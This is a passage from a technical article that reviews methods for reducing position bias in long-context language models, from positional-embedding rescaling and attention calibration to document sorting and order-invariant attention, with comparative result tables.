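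Some experiments support the first half of this argument. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The probes could locate the key information in the prompt even when the model answered wrongly, a pattern the paper calls "know but don't tell". This is not conclusive, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (2025), Yu, Jiang and colleagues doubled the attention weights on one key-value pair in the middle of a prompt made of such pairs. The model then retrieved that pair more often, which would have been unlikely if it had lost the pair altogether.

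### Slowing the decay of attention with distance

For a query at position i and a key at position j, dividing every position by a scaling factor s before the RoPE rotation changes each pair's term in the match score from a · cos(φ + (i − j)·g) to

a · cos(φ + (i − j)·g / s)

With a scaling factor of s = 1.5, a token 3,000 places back gets the position signal that the model would normally apply at 2,000. Match scores tend to fall with distance, so scaling slows the fall and distant text keeps more of its score. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*. As they raised the scaling factor, more attention went to the middle third of the prompt.

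Rescaling comes from Positional Interpolation, a 2023 method for fitting longer prompts into the range of positions used in training. Dividing positions by 1.5 puts neighbouring tokens two thirds of a position apart, a distance that never occurred in training, so the model may handle it badly.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, measured both effects on Vicuna-7B with ten documents and 500 questions, using one factor for the whole model:

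| Scaling factor | Gold document first | Middle | Last | Average | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 51.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 17.0 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 64.0% | 57.4% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 65.2% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 63.1% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 59.0% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 59.5% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 2.5 |

A factor of 0.5 lengthens all distances and helps only the last position. Larger factors shift the benefit toward the start of the prompt, and the spread between positions shrinks steadily. Above 1.5, however, the spread shrinks because the good positions get worse. At 2.5, the middle returns to its original score, while the start has lost five points and the end eight. The best single factor gains one point on average, which is within the noise for 500 questions, so later methods combine several factors or several versions of RoPE.

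### Attention Buckets

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Fortify the Shortest Stave in Attention*, pointed out that attention does not fall smoothly with distance. RoPE rotates pair k of a key's d entries by base^(−2k/d) radians per token, where the base is usually 10,000. Raising the base to 20,000 leaves the fastest pair unchanged and almost halves the speed of the slowest. The sum of cosines at these speeds falls with distance, but with peaks and troughs at distances that depend on the base. Chen and colleagues suspected that models overlook facts that lie in a trough.

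To test this, they gave Llama-2-7B either 40 or 50 random key-value pairs and asked for one value. They placed the wanted pair first at the peak nearest the middle of the prompt, then at the nearest trough:

| Base | 40 pairs, accuracy at the peak | Lead over the trough, in points | 50 pairs, accuracy at the peak | Lead over the trough, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.8% | 3.0 | 47.6% | 3.6 |
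| 15,000 | 96.6% | 0.4 | 75.8% | 0.6 |
| 20,000 | 85.2% | 0.2 | 82.6% | 2.2 |
| 25,000 | 70.8% | 0.8 | 59.2% | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 62.2% | 4.6 | 51.8% | 27.4 |

Peaks did better in all ten comparisons, as the theory predicts, but by less than five points in nine of them. The choice of base mattered far more. With 50 pairs, raising the base from 10,000 to 20,000 increased accuracy from 47.6% to 82.6% without any training. This is some of the best evidence that the model could already reach the information. The best base was 15,000 for 40 pairs and 20,000 for 50, so no single value suits every prompt.

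Attention Buckets avoids the choice by running the prompt through the model several times in parallel, each time with a different base. A search picks the bases. It starts from the one used in training and keeps adding the candidate whose peaks lie closest to the troughs of those already chosen, and the other way round. With seven bases the result was 10,000, 17,500, 18,000, 19,000, 20,000, 22,500 and 25,000. Each run j predicts probabilities for the next token, and the method averages these predictions with weights

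α_j = exp(c_j) / Σᵢ exp(cᵢ)

where c_j is the probability that run j gives to its favourite token. The idea is that a run that has found the relevant text will be more confident. The formula is mild, though. A run that is 90% sure gets only 1.8 times the weight of one that is 30% sure, so the outcome is not far from a plain average.

Chen and colleagues designed the method for models that choose among software tools described in the prompt. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 71.3% of requests on ToolBench, a test of that skill, up from 67.3% and level with GPT-4 at the time. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with ten retrieved documents, the method raised Llama-2-7B's score from 48.56% to 50.31%.

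An ablation by Chen and colleagues weakens the case for several passes. A single pass with the base set to 20,000 scored 50.28% on the same questions, and every other single base they tried above 10,000 also beat the original. They reply that the best base changes with the task and prompt length, and that trying them all is impractical. Their key-value results support this. On ordinary questions, however, the gain seems to come from slower rotation in general, and covering every trough adds almost nothing.

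### Ms-PoE

Zhang and colleagues developed multi-scale positional encoding (Ms-PoE), which gives each attention head its own scaling factor. They had noticed that some heads in Vicuna-7B attend to the gold document wherever it appears in the prompt, while others attend only to the beginning and end. Heads that already find the document should change little, and a larger factor would do less harm to the others.

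To tell them apart, Ms-PoE looks at the attention from the last token of the prompt and computes, for each head, the share of tokens that receive at least three times the average weight. It then ranks the n heads of a layer from the highest share to the lowest and gives the head at rank i the factor

r_i = 1.2 + 0.6 × (i − 1) / (n − 1)

The best-scoring head gets a factor of 1.2 and the worst 1.8. The score measures how many tokens stand out in a head's attention, not whether those tokens are relevant. It also depends on the prompt, so the model has to compute attention an extra time to assign the factors.

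On the ten-document test, Ms-PoE raised Vicuna-7B's average over five positions from 61.1% to 65.0%, with gains at all five. Using a factor of 1.5 for every head raised it to only 62.4%. The ranking of heads seemed to matter, since assigning the same factors at random lowered the average over three positions from 62.1% to 61.7%, and assigning them by head number lowered it to 57.8%. But these two arbitrary assignments differ by four points, so a three-point gain from the chosen one is weaker evidence for the score than it appears.

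Other groups had less success with Ms-PoE. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of In-Context Experts Enhance LLMs' Long Context Awareness*, ran it on all 2,655 questions of the standard test. Llama-2-7B fell from 65.1% to 64.3% with ten documents, and Mistral-7B fell from 50.7% to 44.7% with thirty. Yu and colleagues found that it helped six of seven models on multi-document questions, but key-value retrieval collapsed in two of them, falling from 82.3% to zero in Gemma-1.1-7B and from 79.6% to 2.2% in Qwen1.5-7B. Both groups were promoting rival methods and used Ms-PoE's standard settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results. Even so, scaling factors that suit one model can make another much worse.

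### MoICE

Lin and colleagues kept the seven bases of Attention Buckets but combined them inside each attention head, which avoids running the whole model seven times. Their method, MoICE, adds a small neural network called a router to every head. The router takes the current token's query and gives a weight p_j to each base j. The head computes its attention weights once per base and averages them:

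attention = Σ_j p_j · softmax(qᵀ R_j k / √d)

where R_j is the RoPE rotation under base j. Different heads can favour different bases, and a head can change its preference from one token to the next. This matters during a long answer, because each new token moves the text in the prompt one place further away.

Lin and colleagues trained only the routers and kept the model's own weights fixed. Training took one pass over a thousand long conversations, with a penalty for relying on a few bases. On four sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about long texts, Llama-2-7B's average score rose from 47.5% to 50.7%. With equal weights on all seven bases it was 47.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the learned weights. Restricting the router to one base per head did not help either (47.2%).

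The results by position are less tidy:

| Model and method | Gold document at the start | 2nd position tested | 3rd | 4th | End | Average | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 10 documents | 64.1% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 67.5% | 65.1% | 4.9 |
| with MoICE | 65.5% | 66.3% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 65.8% | 65.5% | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 30 documents | 58.4% | 47.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 11.4 |
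| with MoICE | 61.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 12.5 |

On Llama, MoICE evened out a curve that was already almost flat. On Mistral, it raised the average by 2.7 points, a solid gain with 2,655 questions, but it also widened the spread because the first position improved and the last got worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model's attention is limited, so when more goes to the rest of the prompt, less remains for the documents next to the question.

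### LPES and its search

Layer-specific positional embedding scaling (LPES) assigns each layer one scaling factor. The factors stay the same for every prompt, so once they are known, the model runs at its normal speed. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) described this approach, and Lv and colleagues tested it at length in June 2026.

The difficulty is finding the factors. With 32 layers and eleven permitted values from 1.0 to 2.0, there are 11³², or about 2 × 10³³, combinations. Lv and colleagues first tried gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, but it failed to settle and left accuracy below that of the unmodified model. They then required the factors to lie on a smooth curve across the layers. A cubic Bézier curve is a curve whose shape depends on four control points P₀ to P₃:

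B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t·P₁ + 3(1 − t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃

Each point consists of a layer number and a scaling factor. As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve B(t) moves from the first point to the last, bending toward the two middle points. To find a layer's factor, the program solves for the t at which the curve reaches that layer and takes the curve's height there. If the four points are evenly spaced across the layers at heights of 1.0, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.2, the factor halfway up the model is (1.0 + 3 × 1.8 + 3 × 1.8 + 1.2) / 8, or about 1.63. Each point has 32 × 11 = 352 possible places, so about 15 billion combinations of the four points remain.

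A genetic algorithm searches these by imitating natural selection. It starts with a flat curve at 1.5 and makes 31 variants by nudging the control points. It then runs the model with each curve on 200 questions, with the gold document at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and computes

fitness = 0.2 × accuracy at the beginning + 0.3 × accuracy in the middle + 0.5 × accuracy at the end

The search keeps the twelve fittest curves. It creates four more by swapping a control point between two survivors, and another sixteen with further shifts of up to two layers and 0.2 in the scaling factor. It repeats this for up to twenty generations. The fitness score weights the end of the prompt most heavily because Lv and colleagues had observed that scaling tends to improve results at early positions and worsen them at late ones.

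To test whether the curve needs to be smooth, Lv and colleagues also let the algorithm choose all 32 factors freely. After twenty generations the free search had reached only 60.2%, compared with 63.6% for the curve, but its better solutions were also the smoother ones. Straight lines between the control points gave 63.1%, so using a Bézier curve in particular hardly matters.

### Comparing the four methods by position

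Lv and colleagues tested all these methods on 500 questions held out from the search. Vicuna-7B received ten documents and Qwen2.5-7B received twenty. "One factor" means Positional Interpolation with the mean of the LPES factors applied to every layer.

| Model and method | Average | Position spread | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, unmodified | 59.9% | 15.0 | 70.4% | 58.0% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 60.4% |
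| One factor | 60.4% | 15.0 | 71.2% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| Attention Buckets | 63.0% | 13.0 | 72.6% | 61.4% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| Ms-PoE | 63.5% | 13.6 | 72.6% | 61.4% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| MoICE | 63.3% | 11.0 | 71.6% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| LPES | 63.6% | 10.4 | 71.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 63.0% | 10.8 | 69.4% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
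| One factor | 63.0% | 10.2 | 68.6% | 62.0% | 62.2% | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Attention Buckets | 63.4% | 9.4 | 69.6% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Ms-PoE | 63.2% | 9.2 | 69.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 61.4% |
| MoICE | 63.5% | 7.4 | 68.4% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| LPES | 66.4% | 6.6 | 69.6% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% | 65.4% |

On Vicuna, the differences between the four methods are too small to rank them. Each method answered the same 2,500 prompts (500 questions at five positions). LPES got 1,591 right, Ms-PoE 1,584, MoICE 1,583 and Attention Buckets 1,575. (The printed average for Ms-PoE is 63.5%, but the figures in its row average 63.4%.) LPES's lead of seven answers over Ms-PoE would be statistically significant only if the two disagreed on at most about a dozen prompts, and two methods that alter the position signals so differently must disagree on many more. Five repeats of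 the LPES search, each with a fresh set of 200 questions, gave averages from 63.5% to 63.9%, so the search is stable, but this does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

With LPES, the model answered 93 more prompts correctly than it did unmodified, which is hard to attribute to chance. All four methods achieved most of that improvement. Vicuna still scored about ten points higher when the gold document came first than when it was anywhere else.

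LPES has a real lead on Qwen, with 73 more correct answers than MoICE, the runner-up. The largest gain is in the exact middle, one of the three positions where the search measured accuracy, but accuracy at the 25% and 75% positions also rose by about four points. LPES had an advantage over its rivals because its search used 200 examples of this task, whereas Ms-PoE ran with its standard factors.

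The key-value results, with 50 pairs for Vicuna and 150 for Qwen, need a correction:

| Model and method | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, unmodified | 95.2% | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 79.6% |
| One factor | 98.6% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 89.0% |
| LPES | 99.4% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% |
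| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 99.8% | 88.6% | 92.6% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| LPES | 99.8% | 97.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |

The LPES paper reports an average of 80.9% for the unmodified Vicuna and a gain of 11.2 points. The six figures in the row average 79.6%, so the paper understates the gain, which is 12.5 points. More importantly, a single scaling factor for all layers already achieves 9.4 of those points. It also beats Ms-PoE (83.3%), whereas Zhang and colleagues found that Ms-PoE did better. They measured only 36.2% for an unmodified Vicuna-7B on 50 key-value pairs, less than half the figure here. Their model version or prompt may have differed, but the baselines are too far apart to compare key-value gains across papers.

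The factors found on multi-document questions also helped on L-Eval, a collection of questions about long texts, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.7% to 62.7% and MoICE reached 61.4%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with short prompts, Vicuna's score fell from 49.9% to 49.0%.

### CALIOPE

Position numbers do not have to be consecutive. *Position Engineering* (2024) exploited this by adding placeholder tokens that take up position numbers but contribute no text, and it found that one setting improved retrieval-based answers across several datasets and models. CALIOPE, the method that Zehle and Aßenmacher proposed, inserts gaps between the position numbers of successive documents. A token at position t in document m gets the new number

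Φ(t) = t + c(m)

where c(m) is the sum of all the gaps before that document. The order of the tokens stays the same. Zehle and Aßenmacher tried three patterns of gaps, which they call calibrators, without tuning any of them:

- Moses puts one gap of 10,000 positions halfway through the documents.
- Hourglass puts a gap after every document, small at both ends of the prompt and up to 1,000 positions in the middle.
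- Decay starts with gaps of nearly 1,000 positions and makes each one 5% smaller than the last.

They tested these with 100 documents, about 16,000 tokens, on three samples of 500 questions. A larger model judged the answers.

| Model and calibrator | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 27.5% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 44.5% | 17.1 |
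| Moses | 50.1% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 50.1% | 52.1% | 2.0 |
| Decay | 47.8% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 49.1% | 53.1% | 5.3 |
| Hourglass | 42.2% | 45.8% | 50.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, unmodified | 56.9% | 50.9% | 53.1% | 51.9% | 56.6% | 5.9 |
| Moses | 54.4% | 51.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 3.7 |
| Decay | 55.1% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 56.1% | 6.4 |
| Hourglass | 40.5% | 38.4% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 55.5% | 17.1 |

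The Llama result is the most striking in this group of methods. The unmodified model did far better with the gold document at the end than at the start. Moses raised the weak positions without lowering the strong one, bringing every position to between 50% and 53%. Llama also did slightly better with 100 documents and Moses than with 20 documents and ordinary numbering (46% to 50%). Moses therefore seems to repair a more general weakness with long prompts as well as the bias.

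CALIOPE may well work on Llama for a reason that nobody has yet identified. Ms-PoE and LPES shorten distances so that attention decays less, whereas CALIOPE lengthens them. Moses puts the first document 10,000 positions further from the question, and Decay puts it almost 19,000 further. If decay with distance had caused Llama's poor results at the start of the prompt, both changes should have made those results worse. Zehle and Aßenmacher argue that Moses keeps documents out of the troublesome middle of the position range, but the first document was never in the middle.

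The calibrators helped Qwen little and did some harm. Moses reduced the spread by two points, mainly by lowering accuracy at both ends. When Zehle and Aßenmacher scored the same experiment by string matching instead, Moses widened Qwen's spread from 10.9 to 13.1 points. Hourglass lowered accuracy at the start by 16 points and created a strong bias toward the end.

The results for the two models reversed on a harder task, which required combining two facts hidden in irrelevant text. With 8,000 tokens of such text, Moses raised Qwen's score from 25.3% to 38.3% and lowered Llama's from 12.5% to 10.8%. With no irrelevant text, Hourglass lowered Llama's score from 34.5% to 16.4%. Users would have to test each calibrator on their own model and task, and would do better to switch it off for short prompts.

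### Scaling a single hidden-state channel

All the methods so far adjust the numbers that enter RoPE. Yu and colleagues argue that this leaves a second source of position bias untouched. Because of the causal mask, a token near the start of the prompt can attend to only a few others, while a token near the end can attend to thousands. This difference affects the hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next, and later layers can detect the effect.

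They tested the claim on Mistral-7B with 50 key-value pairs. They changed the attention mask in the early layers only, so that the wanted pair's tokens could no longer attend to the pairs before it, as if it stood first. They then measured attention in layers 15 to 20, where the mask and RoPE were unchanged. Attention to the wanted pair rose wherever the pair stood, and for a pair in the middle it almost reached the level for a pair at the start. Only the hidden states could have carried the effect from the early layers to the later ones. Giving the wanted pair the last pair's RoPE positions helped less, and giving it the first pair's positions did harm when the wanted pair stood near the end.

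A hidden state in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 entries, or channels. Yu and colleagues look for one that acts as a position counter:

1. They run 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens through the model and average each channel's value at each position, which cancels out the effect of the words.
2. They fit a curve to each channel and keep those that rise or fall steadily in more than a quarter of the layers.
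3. From these they take the ten smoothest, measured by how little the slope changes.
4. They scale each of the ten in turn on 100 key-value examples and choose the channel, and the multiplier, with the lowest error.

In Mistral-7B, the selected channel is 213, and its multiplier of 0 erases it. In Llama-2-7B, it is channel 2,393, and its multiplier of −1 reverses its sign. The fourth step is necessary because, without it, the search picked a channel for Llama-2-7B that left the model slightly worse than before. A channel can therefore track position without causing the bias.

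Scaling the channel everywhere made the models unstable. Yu and colleagues therefore apply the change only in the middle layers and only when computing the attention of the last token, the one from which the model predicts the next word. They arrived at this arrangement by trial and error, as they say themselves. The table compares each model before and after the change, with 20 documents or 140 key-value pairs:

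| Model | Documents, average | Documents, position spread | Key-value pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.3% → 40.6% | 14.4 → 18.2 | 55.6% → 63.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.1% → 49.3% | 11.4 → 14.8 | 71.0% → 53.9% |
| Vicuna-7B-16K | 53.1% → 56.4% | 24.6 → 12.6 | 20.0% → 31.1% |
| Vicuna-13B-16K | 50.2% → 52.7% | 23.0 → 19.8 | 62.2% → 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5% → 60.9% | 7.6 → 7.6 | 94.2% → 94.2% |
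| Gemma-1.1-7B | 28.0% → 34.6% | 4.4 → 4.6 | 82.3% → 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 56.8% → 58.3% | 21.2 → 13.8 | 79.6% → 92.5% |
| MPT-30B | 47.4% → 50.0% | 42.2 → 34.4 | 50.7% → 65.9% |

Average accuracy on documents rose for all eight models, including MPT-30B, which the other methods cannot help because it does not use RoPE. The effect on the spread depends on where in the prompt a model did best before. The four models whose spread fell had all strongly favoured the start. The two Llama-2 models already did best at the end, and scaling the channel raised the end further, so they became both more accurate and more biased. This fits Yu and colleagues' interpretation that the channel pulls attention toward the start and that weakening it moves attention later in the prompt. Scaling also lowered Llama-2-13B's score on key-value retrieval by 17 points, which they do not explain.

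The averages hardly changed on LongBench's mixed tasks, where Yu and colleagues suggest position bias matters less. They add that newer models, such as Qwen2.5, are already close to perfect on retrieval tests of this kind and may have little left to gain.

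## The case for spending extra computation on each query

Most methods of rescaling position signals apply one setting to every prompt, but no single setting suits all prompts. Other remedies avoid relying on a single setting by doing extra computation on each query. Some measure the bias and cancel it, while others rearrange the computation so that the order of the documents cannot affect the answer. No scaling factor can guarantee this property, which is called order invariance.

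Supporters think the guarantee is worth the extra computation, particularly when a model has to choose between candidates. Language models often judge which of two answers to a question is better. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed Llama-3-70B's verdict in 10% of comparisons and Qwen-1.5-4B's in 39%.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) proposed attention calibration in *Found in the Middle: Calibrating Positional Attention Bias Improves Long Context Utilization*. They first examined questions that Vicuna-7B got wrong when the gold document was tenth of 20. Documents near the beginning and end received the most attention, even after shuffling. In 74% of these cases, the document that the wrong answer most resembled was among the half of the documents that received the most attention. This correlation suggests, but does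 not prove, that misplaced attention causes many of the errors.

The method treats the attention a document receives as a sum:

attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

Here k is the document's position, and attention means the average weight on the document's tokens when the model predicts the next token. To estimate the bias, the program places the same dummy document at each position in turn. The dummy's relevance never changes, so any change in its attention must come from its position. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document at the same position removes the bias:

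relevance(document) − relevance(dummy) = attention(document, k) − attention(dummy, k)

The dummy's own relevance remains unknown, but it is the same for all documents and does not affect their ranking. An invented example with three documents of equal length shows the effect:

| Position | Document | Attention to the document | Attention to the dummy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
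| 2 | B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | C | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Calibration moves B from last to first in the attention ranking. The method then divides each document's difference by a constant, the temperature, and applies a softmax across the results to get each document's share of the total attention. With a temperature of 0.04, the scaled differences are 1, 3 and 1, which give shares of about 11%, 79% and 11%. The total stays at 0.80, so B rises from 0.22 to 0.63 while A and C fall to about 0.09 each. Hsieh and colleagues made this change only in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, because changing earlier layers could make the output unstable.

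The model, which treats attention as the sum of a document's relevance and a position bias, was tested on 100 questions with 20 documents each. If the model is right, a position that attracts more attention than another for one document should do so for every document, and this held for 83% of the pairs compared. Likewise, a document that attracts more attention than another at one position should do so at every position, which held for 72%. Chance would give 50% in both tests. The model also implies that the gap in attention between two documents is the same at every position, and the rank correlation between gaps at different positions was 0.76. A version that multiplies relevance and bias scored 0.75, so the data hardly favour adding them. The 72% is the weakest of these results, because it means that position decided which document received more attention in more than a quarter of the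 pairs.

Even so, the correction greatly improved the ranking of documents. Hsieh and colleagues put the gold document in the middle and measured Recall@3, the share of questions for which it ranked among the top three. With 20 documents, ranking by raw attention scored 0.21, barely above the 0.15 expected from random picks, while ranking by calibrated attention scored 0.68. Ranking documents by how probable they made the question, the idea behind LongLLMLingua's document score, reached 0.58. This is good evidence that a model's attention can identify a relevant document even when position bias obscures it.

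The answers improved less than the ranking. With 20 documents from the standard test, the results were:

| Model and method | Gold document 1st | 10th | 20th | Average | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, unmodified | 71.9% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 56.6% | 24.6 |
| with calibration | 66.4% | 56.2% | 51.8% | 58.1% | 14.7 |
| Tulu-2-7B, unmodified | 56.9% | 35.3% | 46.6% | 46.3% | 21.6 |
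| with calibration | 57.2% | 43.1% | 61.5% | 53.9% | 18.4 |

On Vicuna, calibration raised accuracy by nine points when the gold document was in the middle of the prompt but lowered it by more than five when it was at the start, so the average rose by only 1.5 points. Tulu's average rose much more, mostly because of gains at the end of the prompt, and the middle remained its weakest position. Accuracy with the gold document in the middle rose by 5 to 15 points across both models, two sets of questions, and prompts of 10 or 20 documents.

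Hsieh and colleagues also combined calibration with LongLLMLingua's document ordering and concluded that the combination did best throughout. But in their own results with 20 documents, Tulu scored 47.3% with the combination and 53.9% with calibration alone.

Calibration needs one extra pass through the model for each position, so a prompt with 20 documents takes about 20 extra passes before the one that produces the answer. Hsieh and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to study the bias and hope that others will find versions that need less computation. The method in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) needs only two passes. It applies to embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search. It divides the text into blocks and gives every block the same total attention. This suits a vector that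 should represent all parts of a text equally, but it would not be enough for a model answering a question, which has to favour the relevant document.

### Sorting the documents by attention

Attention Sorting uses attention to move the documents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, had noticed that a relevant document usually receives more attention than a distractor in the same position, even when the model fails to use it. Their procedure has four steps:

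1. Run the prompt through the model until it produces the first token of an answer.
2. Add up the attention that each document received, over all layers and heads.
3. Put the documents in order of attention, with the highest last, next to the point where the model writes.
4. Repeat as often as desired, then generate the answer from the final order.

Repeating the sort helps because the attention scores still contain the bias. In a model that strongly favours the end of the prompt, a relevant document near the start may receive more attention than its neighbours but less than distractors near the end. The first sort then moves it only part of the way towards the end. It receives more attention there, so the next sort moves it further.

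Peysakhovich and Lerer tested sorting on SynthWiki, a set of 990 questions about fictional people whose short biographies GPT-4 had written, so that no model could answer from memory. A prompt of 30,000 tokens held about 180 biographies. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model tuned for questions about long texts needed only two sorts to recover most of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant biographies and match Anthropic's Claude 2. Two models without this tuning kept improving up to the fifth sort, and their accuracy more than doubled.

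Each new order makes most of the cache useless, so every sort requires another prefill of nearly the whole prompt. Five sorts and an answer take six prefills. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested in a footnote that correcting for the attention each position normally receives might make repeated sorting unnecessary, but they doubted that one correction would work across tasks or even across questions.

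In the tests by Hsieh and colleagues, Attention Sorting had a higher average than calibration in five of eight comparisons. With 20 documents from the standard test, it raised Vicuna to 62.9%, compared with 58.1% for calibration. But Attention Sorting, which sorts by uncorrected attention, lowered Tulu from 46.3% to 44.6%.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested the idea from that footnote in June 2026. They estimated the bias from the prompt itself, without a dummy document. Nearly all the documents in a long prompt are distractors, so the typical attention at each position should mostly reflect the bias. The program sets aside the few documents with the most attention, fits a curve to the rest by position, and subtracts this curve from the raw scores or divides by it. It then sorts once. The test used SynthWiki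 prompts of about 28,000 tokens and 600 questions per model:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One debiased sort | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

On the first model, a single ordinary sort already moved the gold document to position 165 of 166 on average, so there was nothing left to correct. The YaRN model, which had an extended context window but no instruction tuning, strongly favoured the end of the prompt. Debiasing added almost nine points on this model, only 37% of the gain from four further sorts.

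These results warrant some caution. An automated research system called FARS devised the study, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which the human authors reviewed and lightly edited. Both models date from 2023, and the study tested them on only one kind of task. FARS also chose the debiasing settings using the same questions it used for the results, but this should have raised the debiased sort's score, which makes the 15-point shortfall more convincing.

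Distance may weaken the signal of relevance as well as the attention that every document receives, which would explain why the correction wasn't enough. A relevant document 25,000 tokens back might stand out so little that noise hides the difference, and subtracting the average bias would not recover it. Moving the document closer would strengthen the signal itself. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the fact that division worked better than subtraction on the YaRN model. The curve may also have been a poor estimate of the bias.

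### Averaging over several orders

The most direct way to cancel an effect of order is to run the prompt in several orders and average the results. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what to have at home in a power failure, to which the right answer is flashlights and extra batteries. They rotated the four options so that each appeared once in each slot. A small model with its weights rounded to 4 bits chose slot A all four times, so it was right only once. Averaging each option's probability over the four orders cancelled the preference for slot A, since it had helped every option once. The flashlights then came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option.

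Over 1,200 questions, averaging four orders raised the accuracy of the full-precision Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 54.8% and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 67.4% to 71.2%. Averaging therefore improved more than consistency, since picking an order at random would have left accuracy unchanged. It requires four passes per question, but lower-precision weights can offset some of the extra computation. With 6-bit weights, four passes read 1.56 times as much weight data as one full-precision pass, and the smaller model scored 55.9%.

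Averaging over a cycle does not give full order invariance. Khan and colleagues ran a second cycle starting from the reversed order, and its averaged answers still differed from the first cycle's for 19% of questions on the smaller model and 15% on the larger one, down from 42% and 28% with single orders. Guaranteeing full invariance requires running every possible order, which means two runs for a pair of answers, 24 for four options and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 documents. Averaging also works best when the answer is a single token, such as a letter. Different written answers have no obvious average, although a program can take a vote.

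### Masking documents from one another

A model can achieve order invariance in a single pass if it processes each document as though the others were absent. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design. It changes the attention mask so that tokens in one document can't attend to any other document. All the documents use the same position numbers, starting from zero. The question's tokens are numbered from the end of the longest document and can attend to everything. Swapping two documents changes neither the mask nor the distances between tokens, so the answer stays the same.

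Processing the documents separately even saves computation. For twenty documents of 150 tokens each, the model computes about 226,000 query-key matches per head and layer, compared with 4.5 million when it processes them as one text.

The drawback is that the model can combine information from different documents only when it processes the question and generates the answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* that the method does little more than combine separate readings of each document. The model must also handle many tokens that share one position, which never happened in training.

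*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) shows how much isolating the documents can lower scores. On the standard test with Llama-3.1-8B, parallel context windows scored about 12% with 10 documents and 2% with 30, while the unmodified model stayed near 53%. Set-Based Prompting, a 2024 method that also isolates the documents, scored 42.5% with 10 documents and 14.1% with 30, though its scores did not vary with position.

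The same approach can work for other tasks. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes InvariRank, which uses masks and shared positions to rank films and books for a user in a single pass. Its rankings were competitive and hardly changed when the candidates were reordered. Judging whether a film suits a user may require little information about the other films, but answering a question with hard distractors often requires the model to compare documents.

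### How PINE makes order irrelevant

PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the exchange of information between documents and removes their order in a different way. It needs no training and makes two changes to attention in every layer.

PINE's first change is to the causal mask. It lets all documents attend to each other but keeps the mask within each document, because word order matters there.

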